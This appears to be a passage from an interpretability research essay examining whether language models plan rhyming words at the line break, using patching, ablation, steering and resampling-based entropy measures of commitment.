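If the intervention works by putting the model in an abnormal state, it would have no effect until the change reached four times the normal size, and random changes of that size would also destroy the rhyme. If it makes "green" more likely everywhere, it would work at normal strength, but the model would also predict "green" in the middle of the line. If the effect comes from the model reading its own text, "green" would appear when the model writes freely, but the model would show no extra preparation for it when the line's text is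 held fixed.

The last column shows the case where the researchers have created a plan. Adding "green" works at normal strength and makes words that lead up to it more likely, so most published tests would count this as planning. But a natural state from a "green" couplet has no effect, and neither does removing "rabbit". Only these two measurements clearly distinguish a created plan from one that the model uses.

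Real results would probably be less clear. Suppose the natural swap produced "green" 40% of the time, but the model still produced "rabbit" 58% of the time after ablation. The newline would then carry an ending that the model can use but doesn't need. The model might recover "rabbit" from the rhyme cue or from another candidate word's features. Makelov and colleagues also point out that normally inactive components can take over when researchers change a representation. Ablating the direction while blocking attention to the end of the first line would help show whether such a backup exists.

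The same experiment can test the transcoder. Before the ablation, the researchers would use the attribution graph to predict how the ablation will affect an earlier word. Suppose "like" has a 40% probability after "His hunger was", and they predict that this will fall to 10% without "rabbit". A result of 12% would support the path in the graph from "rabbit" to "like". If "like" stayed at 38% while "rabbit" fell to 15% of endings, the newline would affect the ending, but the graph would be wrong about how the model prepares for it.

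With 500 lines, chance could move a rate of 60% about four points up or down, so the fall from 60% to 54% after a random change would mean little. More lines from the same couplet would make the figures more precise but wouldn't show whether the result holds for other couplets, and Ma and Rui's success rate varied widely between pairs of prompts. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment on perhaps 50 couplets, chosen before checking which ones contained a "rabbit" feature or its equivalent.

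## Is the model committed to a word, or still holding several options?

Even if an experiment showed that a model uses its newline state to reach "rabbit", we wouldn't know what that state contains. It could hold the sound of the first line's last word, a short list of possible endings, or a single chosen word, and any of these could produce the same couplet.

### Three ways to reach the same rhyme

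Maar and colleagues tested models on the first line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", after which the second line might end in "night" or "light". There are at least three ways to get there:

- Cue lookup: the model keeps the sound of "tight" available and looks for a rhyme only when the line is nearly over.
- Candidate set: "night" and "light" are both active early on, perhaps with different strengths, and the wording can leave room for either.
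- Commitment: the model has settled on "night", and nothing that normally happens later in the line changes this.

A model could pass through all three while writing one line. It might start with only the sound, narrow the options to two words after a few tokens, and settle on "night" as it writes "in the dead of". So a good test has to show whether and when the model settles on a word.

### Changing the cue and changing the newline

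Patching at the rhyme cue can't show whether a model looks up the cue late, holds several candidate words or commits to one at once, because patching in the lowest layers is close to editing the prompt. The model would switch to the new rhyme in all three cases. The same is true of steering at the cue, which Maar and colleagues found typically works in the lower layers.

Changing the model's state at the newline is more informative. Both prompts have the same token there, so their states differ only because of what attention has brought from earlier positions and what the model has computed from it. If swapping the states changes the rhyme, later positions must be able to get the rhyme from the newline, though a copy of the cue's sound there would be enough for that.

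Some of the evidence from Gemma-3-27B suggests that the newline holds information copied from earlier in the text rather than words worked out there. Five attention heads account for most of the newline's effect on the rhyme. MLP blocks are where we might expect a model to turn a sound into a list of words, but when Ma and Rui swapped the outputs of these blocks at the newline, they never got the other rhyme. If later positions relied on words worked out in those blocks, the swaps should have had some effect.

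However, the five heads are in layers 28 and 30 of 62, so the model has almost half its layers to work out rhymes at the cue before these heads act. The heads could therefore be copying candidate words along with the sound.

### Which state fits which model?

Claude seems to have been considering more than one word in the carrot couplet, because features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline. We can't infer from the original line that Claude had committed to "rabbit", because the researchers had it write its most probable token at every step. With that setting, even a model with only a slight preference for "rabbit" would write the same line every time.

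Qwen-3's behavior fits cue lookup, since Hanna and Ameisen found that it goes back to the first line for the rhyme sound only a few tokens before the end of the second. A "night" feature is occasionally active just before "in the night", which suggests that the model sometimes selects the word slightly earlier.

It is less clear whether Gemma-3-27B has committed to a word. Maar and colleagues had some success steering it towards "night" rather than "light", and more than with Gemma2 9B. This should have been impossible if the model's newline state held only the sound "-ight". But their vector may also have carried a topic, such as darkness, that leads to "night" through the words in between. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. This would fit the Claude result, but the experiment they describe used a single test line.

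Smaller models show little sign of candidate rhymes at the newline. Jacopin examined every transcoder feature active there in four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and found that features promoting the coming rhyme were no more common than in the middle of a line. Together with the failed patching in Gemma 2 2B, this suggests that these models find the rhyme late, although the search could have missed the same things as Jacopin's steering tests.

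### When do models settle on an answer?

The closest studies of commitment concern answers to questions. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a method that would also work for verse. Researchers cut off a response after each token, have the model write many new continuations from each cut, and count the final answers. The paper applied this to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found "forking tokens", where choosing one token instead of another leads to a very different outcome. Some were ordinary tokens, such as a space.

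Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. When they sampled hundreds of continuations from each cut, the mix of answers stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, then changed abruptly at a few forks. Most of the other fluctuations seen in smaller samples were noise.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, asked whether steering still works after a model has committed to an answer. In their main example, Llama-3.2 3B had to work out the profit or loss on a book. The correct answer, a 3% profit, remained a real possibility until the model wrote the word "loss" at token 114. The researchers tried steering towards the correct answer from every position, which worked fairly often before "loss" and almost never afterwards. Across positions,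 steering success correlated with the answer's probability without steering (0.57, with both on a log scale).

The model's apparent commitment at token 114 may be mostly due to the text already written. Once a response contains "loss", it is hard to continue it towards a profit, whatever the hidden states represented before. In verse, "the dead of" would make "night" hard to avoid in much the same way.

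Zur and colleagues tested whether hidden states contain information beyond the text itself by training linear probes to predict the mix of final answers. One probe used Llama's own states, and another used the states of Gemma-2 2B as it processed the same text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual mixes was 0.11 for Llama's states and 0.19 for Gemma's, where 0 would be perfect. Llama's states therefore seem to contain some information about its coming answer that Gemma doesn't extract from the text. This is modest evidence, because Gemma-2 2B is the smaller model and its states may capture less of the text's meaning. Another limitation is that the probes were tested on held-out positions, and neighbouring positions often have nearly the same mix of answers.

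Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured commitment without sampling. They asked Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write five lines ending in a verdict. At each token before the verdict, they compared the log-probabilities of the two answers as continuations:

$$\delta=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no}).$$

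They counted the model as committed from the first token at which the eventual answer led by at least 2 and never lost the lead afterwards. A lead of 2 gives that answer about 88% of the probability shared by the two answers. On average, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. This gap was longest on a task where the model compared two sums. The model settled after roughly five tokens on that task, and its accuracy was 84%, compared with 100% on the parity tasks. It could also settle early on a wrong answer. Steering changed $\delta$ but didn't reliably change the model's written answer.

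*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports much later commitment. The test gives a model part of a written calculation, asks for the answer immediately, and counts the model as committed only from the point after which its answer stays correct. Models could often answer correctly from the prompt alone, but they did worse partway through the reasoning and became committed near the end.

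The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. They also define commitment differently, since a model that settles early on a wrong answer counts as committed only in the first study. Zhang and colleagues' definition suits rhyme better because rhyme has no single correct word. Both definitions require the answer to stay the same for the rest of the text, but the word a model favours at the newline might change.

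### Measuring commitment in a couplet

The score $\delta$ itself doesn't transfer well to verse. It measures how likely the model is to write an answer next, and the chance of "night" coming straight after "and left" says little about how the line will end. Resampling avoids this problem. Researchers would cut the second line after each token, have the model finish it 500 times from each cut, and count the last words. If $p(w)$ is the share of lines that end in $w$, the uncertainty about the ending is the entropy

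$$H=-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w).$$

It is 0 bits if every line ends in the same word and 1 bit if two words are equally common.

For a reference point, suppose that a model uses eight "-ight" words equally often across many different couplets. The uncertainty within the rhyme family is then $H_{\text{ref}}=\log_2 8=3$ bits. We can define commitment as the share of this uncertainty that has gone:

$$C=1-\frac{H}{H_{\text{ref}}}.$$

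Here is how it might change after the line about the forest path, with invented numbers:

| Second line so far | "night" | "light" | "sight" | "bright" | $H$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 1.72 bits | 0.43 |
| "and left them" | 50% | 40% | 5% | 5% | 1.46 bits | 0.51 |
| "and left them walking blindly in the" | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.47 bits | 0.84 |

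In the first row, "night" and "light" each contribute $0.4\times1.32=0.53$ bits, and "sight" and "bright" each contribute $0.1\times3.32=0.33$ bits, for a total of 1.72 bits. The model has two main candidates at the newline and settles on one somewhere between "them" and "the".

Only the timing of the fall from 1.72 to 0.47 bits is informative about planning, because uncertainty about the ending would fall even if the model were improvising. Averaged over many lines, that uncertainty can't rise as the model writes, since each new word can only add information.

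Varied endings are stronger evidence about whether the model had committed to a word at the newline than a single dominant ending is. All 500 lines start from the same hidden states, so if 40% end in "night" and 40% in "light", the choice must have depended on words sampled later, and the model hadn't committed at the newline. If 95% end in "night", the model might have committed, or the first line might just leave few sensible rhymes, as a line ending in "grab it" does.

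These estimates also depend on how many continuations researchers sample. Bigelow and colleagues found that noise falls with the square root of that number, so halving the noise takes four times as many continuations. Even with 200 per position, two independent estimates assigned about 4.5% of the probability to different answers. Small samples also make a model look more committed than it is, because they miss rare endings. With 20 lines, the estimate in the first row would be about 0.1 bits too low on average, compared with less than 0.01 bits for 500. Researchers would need to resample after every token, because a line of verse may have only eight. With 30 continuations per position, the error near forks more than doubled when Bigelow and colleagues sampled every 16 tokens instead of every four.

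An earlier fall in uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean better verse. Maar and colleagues found that, among couplets that rhymed reliably, models that acted on the rhyme earlier didn't necessarily rhyme better. In some cases, the rhyming word came before the line would naturally have ended.

### Tests that would separate the three states

The table lists two kinds of cue lookup because the model could get the sound directly from the first line or from a copy at the newline.

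| Test | Sound from the first line | Sound copied to the newline | Candidates at the newline | One word at the newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the second line's attention to the cue | Rhyme fails | Still rhymes, with many different words | The same few words | The same word |
| Swap newline states between two first lines that share a rhyme but usually lead to different words | No change | No change | The proportions shift | The other line's word |
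| Write 500 second lines from one newline | Many rhyming words | Many rhyming words | A few words | Nearly always one word |
| Predict the exact word from the newline state when the rhyme family is already known | Little gain | Little gain | Some gain | Large gain |
| Track uncertainty along the line | Falls late | Falls late | Partly reduced at the newline, then falls at a fork | Close to zero throughout |

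In the first test, the newline must still be able to attend to the cue. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma3 27B can rhyme without attending to the cue as long as it can attend to the newline, which is evidence against the first column for that model. But they counted rhyme families, so the other three columns remain possible. Comparing the exact words with and without blocking would help separate them.

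The swap within one rhyme family is the most direct test of whether the newline carries a word. Suppose one first line leads to "night" 70% of the time and another 20% of the time, and researchers replace the second line's newline state with the first's. If "night" rises from 20% to 60%, the state has carried over 40 of the 50 percentage points between the lines, or 80% of the preference. If it rises only to 22%, most of the preference must come from somewhere else. The two first lines should have similar topics, because otherwise the newline could favour "night" just by making the model write about darkness.

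Repeating the swap partway through the line, with the words so far held fixed, would show how long the newline state affects the ending. If the swap changes the ending after "and left them" but not after "walking blindly in the", then by the second point the ending depends on the words already written rather than on the newline state.

For the prediction test, researchers would train a probe on newline states from many couplets in one rhyme family. If $W$ is the last word, $F$ the family and $Z$ the newline state, the gain is

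$$I(W;Z\mid F)=H(W\mid F)-H(W\mid F,Z).$$

If knowing only the rhyme family leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about the exact word, and also knowing the model's state at the newline leaves 1.7, the state provides 1.3 bits about the word. Some of that information could come from the topic of the first line, so a second probe should use another model's states on the same text, as Zur and colleagues did.

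A similar probe could look for words the model didn't use, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked for the unused correct path in their path-finding task. For a line that ended in "night", researchers could test whether the probe can also detect from the newline state that "light" was an option, with "kite" as a decoy that rhymes but suits the line badly. A positive result would show that the model had represented the alternative, but traces of "light" could remain after the model had rejected it.

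Steering at successive positions until it stops working could place the moment of commitment too early or too late. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that the features that encode a model's future behaviour differ from those that researchers typically use for steering. Steering could therefore fail because it used the wrong direction, even though the model was still undecided.

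Steering near the end of the line may succeed even if the model has already settled on a word. Jacopin added ten randomly chosen features, one at a time, at each position of a poem that stopped just before the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, all ten had their largest effect on the word they each promote when added at the final position, as did nine of ten in Llama 3.2 1B and six of ten in Qwen3-0.6B. These effects were tiny, but they show that even a randomly chosen feature usually has the most influence over the next word at the last position. A steering test there would need random features as a control, and it would still be weak evidence of how long the model had favoured the word it was about to write.
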